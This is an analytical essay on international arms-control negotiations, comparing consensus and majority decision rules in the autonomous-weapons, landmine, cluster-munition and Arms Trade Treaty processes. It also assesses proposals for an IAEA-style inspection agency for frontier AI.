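The two men partly meant different things. Aguirre was writing about international agreements, while Pace later explained that he meant goodwill between regulators and the people they regulate. In Pace's view, AI companies that faced a pointless and costly rule on military systems would expect more such rules and resist them. Both could be right, since a treaty might give diplomats useful experience and still make companies more hostile to regulation.

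Habryka went further and thought it plausible that no useful law existed in this area, because laws have to be simple and withstand people who look for loopholes. He complained that FLI assumed such a law did exist and relied on viral videos and strong rhetoric, with little analysis of how regulation could backfire. Aguirre answered that militaries will have some policy on these weapons whatever campaigners do, and that some good policies make much less sense for a country to adopt without an international agreement. He wanted to compare a treaty with the conventions on biological weapons and outer space, and he called limits on AI developers a "relatively distinct" issue. Separating the two issues answered some of Habryka's complaints about domestic regulation, but it weakened the case for a weapons treaty as a dry run for AI governance, since differences between the two limit what governments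 can learn about one from the other.

Habryka thought the subjects were linked, at least through the people involved. FLI worked on both, so if it acted in an untrustworthy way on weapons, it would find it harder to win trust for laws on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He agreed with Aguirre that the weapons campaign could affect later AI rules, but feared the effect would be harmful.

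This remains unsettled because, without a treaty, governments had no success to build on and companies had no new treaty obligations to resent. The CCW's eleven principles of 2019 did not lead to binding rules, but they required so little of governments that they are a poor test of Aguirre's virtuous cycle. Habryka's concern about trust could apply even to a campaign that never wins a treaty, but testing it would require evidence of how officials and companies came to see FLI.

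### Who built the leading systems

Aguirre conceded that AGI might develop "pretty firmly in the private sector", with military and government involvement secondary. In that case, the work on autonomous weapons would be "less relevant and precedent-setting", and work at bodies like the OECD would matter more. Because nobody knew how AGI would develop, he wanted to plan for several possibilities.

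Trager, Harack and colleagues report in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that industry produced the overwhelming majority of cutting-edge models in 2022. American firms invested about $47 billion in AI that year, while the US government invested an estimated $3 billion. Companies still build the leading models in 2026, so by Aguirre's own account a weapons treaty would have been a less useful precedent than he had hoped.

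The other half of his condition has held up less well, because governments have not stayed in the background. AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare* describes a conflict between the US Department of War and Anthropic over the use of AI in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. This supports Aguirre's view that military questions would catch up with advanced AI, but it is not evidence that a treaty would have helped, since the dispute was between one government and a company in its own country. Blanchard and Goussac make a narrower claim than FLI did. They call policy on autonomous weapons a test of whether countries can govern emerging military technologies, and that claim remains true whoever builds AGI.

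### Trager's alternative to a ban

Robert Trager proposed a different kind of weapons agreement in his 2022 reply to Russell in Issues in Science and Technology. He expected major powers to keep any important weapon they could not replace, so he suggested first preventing its spread and then developing norms on its use. According to the American think tank CNAS (2022), non-proliferation aims to deny countries the underlying technology, while a ban lets them have it but forbids them to develop, produce or stockpile the weapon. Trager granted that the Geneva meetings may have helped to create a moral sanction against autonomous weapons, but he expected that sanction to weaken if effective versions spread and rivals began to use them. Non-proliferation would also require concessions, including security guarantees for countries that gave up a means of defence.

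When a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum asked what the landmine treaty had taught anyone about AGI, Aguirre replied that the Biological Weapons Convention was a better comparison. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) examines that convention and the Outer Space Treaty, and argues that the major powers gave up little in either. British analysts had judged that biological weapons would add a negligible deterrent next to the hydrogen bomb. The space treaty restricted deployments that few people thought militarily effective, and violations were easy to see. The United States also accepted limits on missile defences, then withdrew once the technology began to look viable. The paper found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute.

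A ban on slaughterbots might still have been possible, since Aguirre chose them partly for their low value to major powers. But governments would have gotten little practice at giving up something they badly wanted, and they may badly want AGI.

Trager's 2023 work on civilian AI develops the non-proliferation idea only in part. Trager and colleagues put civilian regulation first because companies lead the field, suitable models of regulation already exist, and arms control is slow and often fails. Civilian rules would serve as "a useful testing ground" for methods that might eventually govern militaries, which reverses Aguirre's order. The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum had also expected agreement on civilian AI to be easier, and Aguirre replied that the point was to show agreement on something that mattered to militaries. One measure in the 2023 proposal resembles non-proliferation,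 since states could refuse to export specialised chips to countries that failed to meet international standards. But a country could gain access by meeting the standards, whereas non-proliferation keeps a technology within a small group of countries.

Trager develops the idea of such a club more fully in other work. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which a country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Emery-Xu and colleagues call their version "NPT+", after the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few powers keep the most advanced AI and agree on norms for using it, while other countries receive some of its benefits as compensation. The arrangement is easier to start because the powers inside the club avoid intrusive inspections. But they can still race one another, so it would not be enough if developers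 kept gaining from dangerous risks as AI improved. Emery-Xu and colleagues thought it too soon to say whether this would work better than verified limits or an international monopoly. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the nuclear model, arguing that it inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

Non-proliferation may suit frontier AI better than the weapons Trager first proposed it for. Training a leading model takes large numbers of advanced chips, and Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a single company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced ones. Small armed drones have no comparable bottleneck, and Aguirre noted in 2020 that China and Turkey were already exporting drones to regions in conflict. However, chip controls don't prevent a thief from copying a trained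 model, which is a file.

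## The case for negotiating outside the consensus forum, 2021 to 2023

After the failed Review Conference of 2021 and the procedural disputes of 2022, campaigners concluded that the CCW was unlikely ever to produce a treaty on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action*, written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic and published in November 2022, advises governments that want a treaty to negotiate one elsewhere, without waiting for those that don't.

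States could negotiate a treaty outside the consensus forum in two ways. A group of willing governments can start an independent process, inviting other states to a series of conferences outside the UN and writing the treaty there. Or the UN General Assembly can vote to convene a negotiating conference open to all its members. Human Rights Watch would accept either, though it found that campaigners had more influence in independent processes. At the 2017 UN talks on banning nuclear weapons, for example, states finished the text behind closed doors.

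Human Rights Watch attributes the success of earlier treaties to four features that it found missing from the Geneva talks. The participants shared a purpose because they had committed to a treaty before negotiating its wording. They could decide by vote, with a two-thirds majority on substantive matters. They worked to a deadline, and they included small states, UN agencies, campaigners and people the weapons had injured.

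It also argues that the consensus rule favors major powers. Every CCW member formally has the same veto, but a major power can use it without much hesitation, while a small state that tries may be ignored or may offend an ally it depends on. A two-thirds rule also has precedent, since the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes it the default for treaty conferences unless the participants choose another rule by the same majority.

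### Landmines and cluster munitions

The first precedent began when the CCW's revised landmine protocol fell short of a ban. Seventy-five states that wanted a ban met in Ottawa for three days, starting on 3 October 1996. Canada had limited participation to governments that endorsed a draft declaration calling for urgent negotiations. When the meeting closed, Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, challenged them to return by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty.

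The states seeking a ban on landmines held four preparatory conferences in the first half of 1997 and negotiated the final text in Oslo that September. Only states that signed a declaration committing them to conclude a treaty that year could take full part in Oslo, and the rest could only observe. The United States took part and asked for a geographical exception and for reservations that would have delayed the treaty's entry into force. Campaigners lobbied successfully against both. In the CCW, which works by consensus, the United States could have blocked the text unless it included them. The delegates adopted the Mine Ban Treaty on 18 September 1997, and 121 states signed it in December. By 2022 it had 164 parties, and its members had destroyed more than 55 million mines.

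Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill people long afterwards. In 2006, months after Israel had used them heavily in Lebanon, a group of states asked the CCW's third Review Conference to negotiate a protocol on them. Several states, including China, Russia, Britain and the United States, opposed the request and blocked it under the consensus rule. On the last day of the conference, Norway announced that it would start a separate process.

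Forty-six states met in Oslo in February 2007 and endorsed the goal of a ban on cluster munitions by the end of 2008. After further conferences in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin on 30 May 2008. Norway and a few partners drafted the texts and revised them after each conference. They avoided the usual UN practice of putting every disputed option in square brackets, which keeps the weakest proposals in the text until the end. Britain, which had opposed negotiations in the CCW, later joined the new convention.

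### The nuclear weapons ban

In the third precedent, states used the General Assembly to start negotiations. The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also review it by consensus, and in 2015 they failed to agree on a final declaration. By then Norway, Mexico and Austria had hosted conferences on what nuclear weapons do to people and the environment, and 127 states had signed a pledge to work towards prohibiting and eliminating them. Later that year, 138 members of the Assembly voted to set up a working group on the subject. The group recommended a treaty, and in 2016, 123 states voted to convene a conference to negotiate one.

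The conference met for a week in March 2017 and three weeks in June and July. It adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons with 122 votes in favour, one abstention and one vote against, from the Netherlands, which could have blocked the treaty alone under a consensus rule. By October 2022 the treaty had 68 parties. The nuclear-armed states had stayed away, which Human Rights Watch counts partly as an advantage because nobody was there to resist ambitious provisions. Their absence is also why the treaty does not oblige any state to give up nuclear weapons it has.

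All three processes were fast. The nuclear ban took about seven months from launch to adoption, the landmine treaty just under a year, and the cluster munitions convention fifteen months. By 2022, the states in Geneva had been discussing autonomous weapons for nine years.

But these cases are weaker evidence for the four features than Human Rights Watch suggests. It picked three processes that ended in treaties and did not compare them with any independent process that failed. All three had all four features, at least to some degree, so it is hard to tell which mattered. Voting may have mattered less than it seems, since delegates never called a vote on the landmine or cluster munition treaties. Human Rights Watch argues that the possibility of a vote made delegates more willing to compromise. That's plausible, but the entry conditions may have mattered more. By the final negotiations, states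 that opposed a ban could only observe, so full participation was limited to states that already supported the aim.

Autonomous weapons also differ from these precedents. Landmine and cluster munition survivors lobbied delegates in person, but in 2022 autonomous weapons had few known victims. The three treaties also ban an entire class of weapon, whereas Human Rights Watch wanted a two-tier treaty on autonomous weapons. States that shared this aim might still disagree about where the ban should stop.

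### One text under three decision rules

The Arms Trade Treaty, which Human Rights Watch did not include among its cases, allows a more direct comparison because states tried to adopt the same text under two decision rules within a week. It is also closer in form to what campaigners wanted for autonomous weapons, since it regulates exports of conventional arms and forbids only some of them. A government may not approve a sale if it knows the buyer will use the arms for genocide or attacks on civilians. For other sales, it must first assess the risk of serious abuses.

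The General Assembly began work on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2006. The United States, the largest arms exporter, voted against the process that year and again in 2008. It changed its position in October 2009 on condition that the negotiating conference work by consensus. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Supports Arms Trade Treaty Process* reports the American argument that consensus would secure the widest support and close loopholes that irresponsible exporters could exploit. Observers suspected another motive, that U.S. leaders did not want a treaty to go ahead without them again, as the cluster munitions convention just had.

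A four-week conference on the Arms Trade Treaty in July 2012 ended without agreement, though UNODA (2013) thought it had come very close. The states tried again in March 2013. On 28 March, Peter Woolcott, the Australian president of the conference, had just announced that the meeting was ready to adopt the text when Iran's delegate raised his flag to object. North Korea and Syria followed. Mexico proposed adopting the treaty anyway, arguing that the UN had no real definition of consensus. The United Nations' *Efforts to Replace Piecemeal System of Global Arms Restraint with Binding Treaty* recounts that Syria's delegate then read out a legal opinion that consensus meant the absence of formal objections, and that Russia called the Mexican idea an "unacceptable manipulation". Woolcott ruled that there was no consensus, and the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Final United Nations Conference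 on the Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) lists the text as not adopted.

Kenya, speaking for itself and eleven other states, proposed taking the text to the General Assembly. The United States, which had demanded the consensus rule, was one of the eleven. On 2 April the Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Another 13 members did not vote, according to the UN General Assembly's voting record, *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013).

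Under consensus, then, three states out of 193 were enough to prevent any treaty, and so nobody would have had new obligations.

Under a two-thirds rule, the treaty passes by a wide margin. The Assembly counts only votes for and against, so the treaty needed 105 of the 157 votes cast and got 154. Even if every state that abstained or did not vote had voted no, it would have needed only 129. With all 193 members voting, blocking a proposal takes 65 states under this rule, compared with one under consensus.

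Yet the vote did not bind any state. In its resolution, the UN General Assembly (2013) only called on states to consider signing the treaty and then joining it. The treaty took effect on 24 December 2014, after fifty states had ratified it, and the ATT Secretariat's *Treaty Status* now lists 118 parties. Of the 154 states that voted yes, 109 have joined. So have 5 of the 13 that did not vote, but only 2 of the 23 that abstained, China and Ecuador. The other two parties, Niue and Palestine, had no vote in the Assembly. Iran, North Korea and Syria have not joined, nor have Russia and India, which abstained.

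The third rule, willing states only, requires some guesswork. The 67 governments that signed on the first day (United Nations, *Arms Trade Treaty Will End 'Free-for-All' Nature of Transfers*, 2013) are a rough stand-in for the states that would have taken part if the treaty's supporters had rejected the American condition in 2009 and started an independent process. Those states would probably have written a stricter treaty. Acheson and Fihn (2013), who campaigned for a strong text, complained that supporters had made concessions to win over sceptical governments. The final treaty covered few types of weapon, dealt incompletely with ammunition and parts, and did not make the arms trade more transparent. Woolcott defended the compromise on the day the treaty opened for signature, saying that a stronger text would have lost some of the treaty's support (United Nations, *Press Conference on Opening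 for Signature of Arms Trade Treaty*, 2013).

| Rule | Outcome | Content | States bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Three states block the text | No treaty | None |
| Two-thirds majority | 154 to 3 in favour | The compromise drafted for consensus | 118 by 2026, each by its own decision |
| Willing states only (hypothetical) | The supporters adopt their own text | Probably stricter | Perhaps 67 at first, with others joining later |

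The choice of rule affects whether a treaty exists and how strict it is, but each government then decides whether to join, so none of the three rules would have bound Iran, North Korea or Syria against their will.

Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty accepted consensus, and the weaker text that came with it, to keep the United States, the largest exporter, in the talks. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it, but has since said that it no longer intends to become a party. *Status of Participation* (2026), presented that March by Carina Solmirano, who heads the treaty's secretariat, shows that parties accounted for less than half of global arms exports from 2021 to 2025. States that have only signed, including the United States, accounted for more than two-fifths. The compromise may still have helped to bring in China, another large exporter, which might not have accepted anything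 stricter.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could not simply have repeated the manoeuvre in 2022. The Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in five days because negotiators had already spent seven years on the text. In Geneva there was no agreed text to take to New York, only a draft protocol from a small group of states. And the United States and Britain, which had worked to get around the objectors in 2013, were themselves objectors in the talks on autonomous weapons.

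### The states that stay out

A treaty negotiated only by willing states may leave out the countries whose conduct matters most. In 2022, 33 states had not joined the Mine Ban Treaty, including China, Russia and the United States. Those three had also stayed out of the cluster munitions convention. Researchers at SIPRI, a Stockholm institute, later warned that any agreement on autonomous weapons would have limited effect without the large military powers, and that the CCW was one of the few places where those powers still discussed arms control. A second set of talks might also duplicate the first and run into the same disputes between governments.

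Human Rights Watch had anticipated several of these objections. Some governments had told it privately that they feared appearing to act in bad faith if they left Geneva while proposals were under discussion. It answered that talks there could continue in parallel, and that the 2019 guiding principles describe the CCW as "an appropriate framework", not the only one. It also pointed out that countries that use or produce a weapon sometimes join negotiations outside the consensus forum. More than half of the countries that stockpiled cluster munitions took part in the Oslo process, as did two-thirds of those that had produced or used them.

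Human Rights Watch's argument was less convincing on membership. In 2022 the CCW had 126 parties, compared with 164 for the Mine Ban Treaty and 110 for the cluster munitions convention, and Human Rights Watch concluded that governments accept independent treaties at least as readily. But the CCW's parties include the United States, Russia and China, which had joined neither of the other treaties, so the totals do not answer an objection about which states are missing.

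The war in Ukraine is the strongest evidence for the objection. Both Russia and Ukraine have openly used cluster munitions, as Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) note in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*. Neither had joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, so they did not violate it. In July 2023 the United States, which had not joined either, agreed to send Ukraine cluster munitions from its own stocks. All three governments used or supplied the weapons once they thought they needed them.

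Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions have behaved differently from states outside it. As of 2022, Human Rights Watch knew of no reports that any member had used cluster munitions since the convention was adopted, and members had destroyed 99 percent of their declared stockpiles, including 178 million small bombs. This is good evidence that members comply, but weaker evidence that the treaty caused their restraint, because governments that expected to need cluster munitions were less likely to join.

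Members can also leave a treaty, as some European states have done with the Mine Ban Treaty, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) from the mine-clearing charity MAG. The withdrawals fit Robert Trager's argument about smaller powers that distrust their neighbours. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the highest toll since 2020, and attributes this partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines. But ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to Myanmar's civil war and to Syria, and its count includes unexploded ordnance, so the total does not measure how well the treaty's members have kept to it.

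### The stigma argument

Human Rights Watch replied mainly that a treaty can change the conduct of states that never join it. Once most countries have outlawed a weapon, even a government that never signed the treaty faces criticism from its allies and its own public if it uses the weapon. It may then decide that using it isn't worth the criticism. On this view, the great powers' absence from the negotiations matters less than it seems and may even help, since the remaining states can write a clearer prohibition.

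The most specific claim for this effect is Acheson and Fihn's, from 2013, that the landmine and cluster munition treaties had brought the global trade in both weapons to a virtual halt, or at least reduced it sharply, even among states that had not joined. Human Rights Watch reported in 2022 that many of the 47 countries that still held cluster munitions but had not joined the convention were phasing them out. If both are right, states outside the treaties changed what they bought and kept as well as what they said. But the American shipments of 2023 were the kind of transfer that the stigma should have discouraged, and they show that it can fail in a major war.

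Other claims are harder to test. Wan and colleagues, who favour an Oslo-style process for autonomous weapons, write that the cluster munitions convention has harmed the reputations of countries that use the weapon, but they do not measure that harm. A campaigner in Oxfam's *Millions of lives to be protected* predicted that the Arms Trade Treaty would affect the behaviour of all states, including Russia and China. China has since joined and Russia has not, but we can't infer much from either decision about whether these countries export arms more carefully.

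Armies may also have stopped buying landmines or cluster munitions because they found better weapons, in which case the decline would have happened without the treaties. A fair test would compare a banned weapon with a similar one that no treaty covers, but none of these advocates attempted that. The available evidence supports a modest version of the stigma argument, in which a treaty makes governments outside it less willing to trade in or keep a weapon they have little use for. It gives much less reason to expect restraint from a government that believes it needs the weapon to avoid losing a war.

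Autonomous weapons would be harder to stigmatise than landmines or cluster bombs, because outsiders cannot easily recognise them. Investigators can photograph a mine or a bomb casing, but the wreck of a drone may not show whether a person or its software chose the target, and the same model may be able to work either way. Turkey, for instance, could deny that the Kargu-2 drones in Libya had been autonomous.

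## Calls for an international AI agency, 2023 to 2024

Campaigners against autonomous weapons wanted a treaty, but for frontier AI the idea of an agency with inspectors caught on in 2023. In March, FLI published its open letter asking for a pause. By June, the UN Secretary-General and the leaders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had both suggested an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear energy and checks that governments don't divert nuclear material to weapons.

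Some people who had worked on autonomous weapons at the Geneva talks also proposed international bodies for AI. But they did not write the best-known proposal, and their own proposals were mostly weaker.

### Proposals from outside the weapons talks

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, published on 22 May 2023, three of the company's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that they thought the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for any project above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. By superintelligence they meant AI dramatically more capable than AGI. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a system. Companies could first adopt some of these rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose them before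 an international agency took over. They also suggested a collective agreement, backed by the agency, to limit how fast frontier capabilities grew each year.

OpenAI's "Governance of superintelligence" proposed exempting models below a capability threshold from licences and audits, and compared the risks of existing systems to those of other internet technologies. The proposal would therefore have left the products OpenAI was selling in 2023 largely unaffected. Its historical examples were nuclear energy and synthetic biology, and it did not mention autonomous weapons or the CCW.

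In June 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would be "favorable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA (Voice of America). He added that he had no power to set one up because "only member states can create it" (SBS Australia). He had also called for a ban on autonomous weapons, but supporting both ideas doesn't show that he derived one from the other.

Other writers quickly took up the idea of an agency. Klein and Patrick (2024), of the Carnegie Endowment's programme on global institutions, opened a paper with OpenAI's proposal. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, in a Yale journal, reports that international leaders suggested some version of an agency more often than any other model it compared. It warns the UN against creating a very broad agency without a specific mandate.

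*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* recommends a general convention with protocols attached, a structure much like the CCW's. One protocol could set up a political council, a scientific commission, a joint laboratory and an agency to set and monitor standards. A core group of countries could adopt the convention first, much as supporters of the landmine treaty did with theirs, and it would eventually apply everywhere. Governments have also used this structure for climate change, so the similarity isn't evidence that anyone borrowed it from the CCW.

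### People who had worked on autonomous weapons

Amandeep Gill is the most direct personal link between the Geneva talks and the calls for an international AI agency. As India's ambassador in Geneva, he chaired the expert group on autonomous weapons in 2017 and 2018, and in June 2022 Guterres appointed him the UN's envoy on technology. Anja Kaspersen was a UN disarmament director in Geneva while Gill was chair. In February 2023, a month before the pause letter, she and the ethicist Wendell Wallach interviewed him for the Carnegie Council's *Technology Governance and the Role of Multilateralism, with Amandeep Singh Gill* (2023).

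Wallach had long wanted an international mechanism for AI, but he doubted the UN could provide one. He said the slowness of its processes "makes many of us skeptical", and he wondered whether to build something outside the UN. Gill replied that the UN is slow partly because it gives every country a say and often seeks consensus. He called this "a tradeoff that we must embrace", since small groups of like-minded countries would leave others behind. He also thought thorough preparation and flexible use of the rules of procedure could speed up the UN's processes.

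Both men were talking about the UN in general here, not the weapons talks specifically. Gill's official view of those talks seems favourable. His biography, published by the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC, 2025), credits him with helping to secure "high-impact international consensus recommendations" on autonomous weapons in 2017 and 2018. These would include the guiding principles that many campaigners found thin.

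Wallach and Kaspersen helped to produce the Carnegie Council's *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023) that July, following workshops in Paris and Geneva. It has five parts:

- a neutral technical organisation to identify the most widely accepted laws and standards;
- a Global AI Observatory to report on AI systems and their compliance with those standards;
- a body with "limited enforcement powers";
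- certification by assessors independent of the developers;
- free technical tools for auditing and transparency.

The observatory would keep registries of harmful incidents, new and expected applications, the testing and deployment of each system, and the origins of data, code and models. Wallach and Kaspersen wanted it to start immediately within an existing institution, because political differences would slow the creation of a new global body. They presented the plan as one that could begin without a treaty, unlike OpenAI's inspectorate. The framework does not mention the CCW.

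Wallach and Kaspersen submitted an AI proposal to Gill's office in September 2023 (Carnegie Council, *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance*, 2023). A former disarmament official was sending the proposal to the former chair of the expert group. That is good evidence that the same people worked on both subjects, but it doesn't show that they drew a particular lesson from Geneva. Wallach, Kaspersen and Anka Reuel later argued in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions* that non-binding standards and codes could help while governments were too slow to create a binding regime with enforcement powers.

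Gill was cautious about binding rules for AI as a whole. He told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that the world was not yet ready for an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He made an exception for "niche applications like lethal autonomous weapons", where he thought legal limits might be necessary. He was therefore more open to binding rules on autonomous weapons than on frontier AI.

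Reuel also co-wrote the 2023 proposal for civilian AI with Robert Trager, who had attended the Geneva meetings of December 2021, and others. They proposed an international organisation that would certify countries' regulation of AI and leave national regulators to deal with the companies. They started with civilian rules because, they argued, arms control is slow and often fails. That is a more explicit lesson from weapons than anything in OpenAI's post or the Carnegie Council framework, though it concerns arms control in general rather than the consensus rule.

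Stuart Russell addressed a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. His written testimony (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*) called for a regulatory framework that could adapt to growing risks and would require systems that violated basic safety requirements to be taken off the market. His summary of the testimony mentions neither Geneva nor an international agency. He told the senators that he had spent the last decade on the problem of controlling AI systems more powerful than people. Human Rights Watch had recruited him to the weapons campaign in 2013, so he took up the two subjects at about the same time rather than moving from one to the other.

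The Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes its mission since its founding in 2014 as steering transformative technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks, which covers both autonomous weapons and frontier AI. Anthony Aguirre argued in 2020 that a weapons treaty would be a dry run for AGI, so he could not have been reacting to the failed Review Conference of 2021 or the procedural disputes that followed.

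Jaan Tallinn, another of FLI's co-founders, joined the advisory body on AI that Guterres convened in October 2023, as did Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Tallinn's connection with autonomous weapons is mainly through FLI. His membership isn't evidence that he wanted an agency, because the body's members wrote a collective report.

It is unclear whether Stop Killer Robots took a position on frontier AI. An organisation could belong to the coalition without having a view on an AI agency.

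### How the IAEA works

The IAEA mostly checks whether governments keep promises they made in other agreements. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to place all their nuclear material under safeguards, the agency's system of checks. The IAEA says it is legally obliged to apply safeguards for 190 states. More than 275 inspectors cover over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

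The process starts with declarations in which each government reports how much uranium and plutonium it has, gives notice of transfers and describes the design of its nuclear facilities. These declarations supply most of the information the agency uses.

Inspectors then compare the declarations with what they find. The IAEA likens this to auditing a bank, where the auditor checks that the books agree and that the money is there. Inspectors count and weigh items, measure radiation and check that a plant matches its declared design. They use seals and cameras to monitor the plant between visits. They also wipe surfaces for dust, because nuclear work leaves particles that a laboratory can identify and that may reveal work the government did not declare. Staff in Vienna add evidence from satellite images and scientific publications.

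When something doesn't match, the agency asks the government to explain. The agency's staff draw a conclusion about each state every year and report it to the Board of Governors, which represents 35 countries. Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors must report any violation to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board.

If the Board finds that a state has broken its commitments, it calls on that state to correct the problem. The statute also requires the Board to report the violation to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can suspend the agency's assistance and ask for the return of equipment, and the members can suspend a persistent violator's privileges. Only the Security Council can authorise military force or impose sanctions that bind every country.

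Iran shows how long this can take. Inspectors found traces of uranium at sites that Iran had not declared, and the agency spent years seeking an explanation. The Board found Iran in violation in June 2025 but did not report it to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months later. In *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, Murphy (2026) wrote that this was the first such report on Iran in twenty years, and thought the Council unlikely to take concrete action because Russia and China are Iran's allies and can veto it. Iran has meanwhile kept inspectors out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in 2025.

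### What each step would mean for frontier AI

| Step | Nuclear material | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them | No counterpart: no treaty limits which models developers may build |
| Declaration | Governments report material and facility designs | Companies or governments could report chips, data centres and large training runs |
| Inspection | Inspectors weigh material, measure radiation and test dust | Inspectors could visit data centres, read records and test models, but AI has no counterpart to the dust |
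| Finding | Analysts compare the accounts and estimate how many weapons the material could make | No counterpart: governments have no agreed measure of when a model is dangerous |
| Board | A majority of those voting decides | Governments could copy the rule |
| Referral | The Security Council decides, subject to five vetoes | The same Council could act, subject to the same vetoes |

Inspectors can only check compliance with a commitment that has already been made. OpenAI's founders referred to "a certain capability" threshold but did not specify it. Governments would first have to choose a forum and a decision rule, then agree on both the threshold and the agency. Creating an agency would therefore still require the kind of negotiation that failed in Geneva.

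Uranium particles can reveal what a nuclear plant has been doing even if its owner has hidden the records. AI training leaves no comparable physical trace, which matters most for secret projects. OpenAI's founders suggested tracking compute and energy use, which could reveal a large data centre. But a data centre that has trained a prohibited model may look just like one that has been forecasting the weather, and an inspector would need the operator's records or special hardware to tell them apart.

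Nuclear inspectors can also estimate how many weapons a stock of uranium could produce. The IAEA estimated that, before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. No one can similarly calculate how many dangerous models a training run could produce. Developers can test a model's abilities, but governments would still have to agree on which results were unacceptable.

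The largest difference between the IAEA and the proposed AI agency is in who would face inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's five recognised nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) accept safeguards only at civilian facilities that they offer, and the IAEA chooses which of these to inspect. The IAEA's full safeguards apply to countries that have promised not to have nuclear weapons. An AI agency built the same way would inspect the countries furthest from the frontier most thoroughly. OpenAI's proposal would require the reverse, because the projects above its threshold would be mainly in the United States and China. Neither country accepts full IAEA inspection, so the IAEA is a weaker precedent for the proposal than the comparison suggests.

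The IAEA also offers countries help with nuclear power, medicine and agriculture in return for accepting inspections. An AI agency could offer access to models or computing power, although companies own most of these.

### A board that can vote

The IAEA's voting rules would appeal to anyone frustrated by the consensus rule in Geneva. Each member of its Board has one vote, and a simple majority of those present and voting decides most questions, though budgets need two-thirds.

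The resolution of September 2026 passed by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions and Russia, China and Niger voting against. If abstentions don't count as votes, 14 in favour would have been enough. In the CCW, which decides by consensus, any one of the three opponents could have blocked it. The June 2025 finding against Iran would also have failed under consensus. The Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline reported that it passed by 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions. Iran's mission complained that the Board had adopted the 2026 resolution "nonconsensually", but this did not change the result.

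Russia and China lost the vote in Vienna, but they can still veto action in the Security Council. Unlike the CCW, the Board can publicly establish by majority vote that a government has broken its promises, but it can't make the government comply.

A majority could not have created the IAEA over the objections of the major powers. The statute took effect only when eighteen states had ratified it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Governments accepted majority voting when they joined, and a country that rejected it could stay out. An AI agency would face the same problem with the United States and China. Other members could outvote them on a board if they joined, but if they refused, a vote by other countries would not give inspectors the right to enter their data centres.

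The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which is partly modelled on the IAEA, goes further. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes its "challenge inspections", which any member can request against another with as little as twelve hours' notice. The accused state can't refuse, and the 41-member council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes if every member takes part. Designers of an AI agency who want to avoid the problems of the Geneva talks might do better to copy this rule than the IAEA's.

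### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Not everyone with experience in disarmament supported an inspectorate. In June 2023 Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute, and Patricia Lewis, a former research director at the London think tank Chatham House, published *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. They called the IAEA's record extraordinarily successful, with the exception of Iraq in the late 1980s, but argued that the agency depends on physical facts about nuclear weapons that are not true of AI.

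Nuclear weapons require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so controlling access to these materials, which also leave measurable traces, controls the weapons. Afina and Lewis described AI, by contrast, as "essentially software-based and general-purpose". They accepted that training could require heavy investment and supercomputers, but noted that developers increasingly designed AI for mass use. Open-source AI, which anyone can download and run, would make the technology even harder to contain.

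Supporters of an agency can reply that advanced chips are the scarce material, and that inspectors can find and count them, along with the buildings and power supplies they need. Wasil and colleagues suggest visits to data centres, access to code, and hardware that alerts an international authority when it detects unauthorised code or networking. OpenAI's founders had also limited their proposal to the most powerful projects, so inspectors would not have to follow every use of AI in an office or on a phone.

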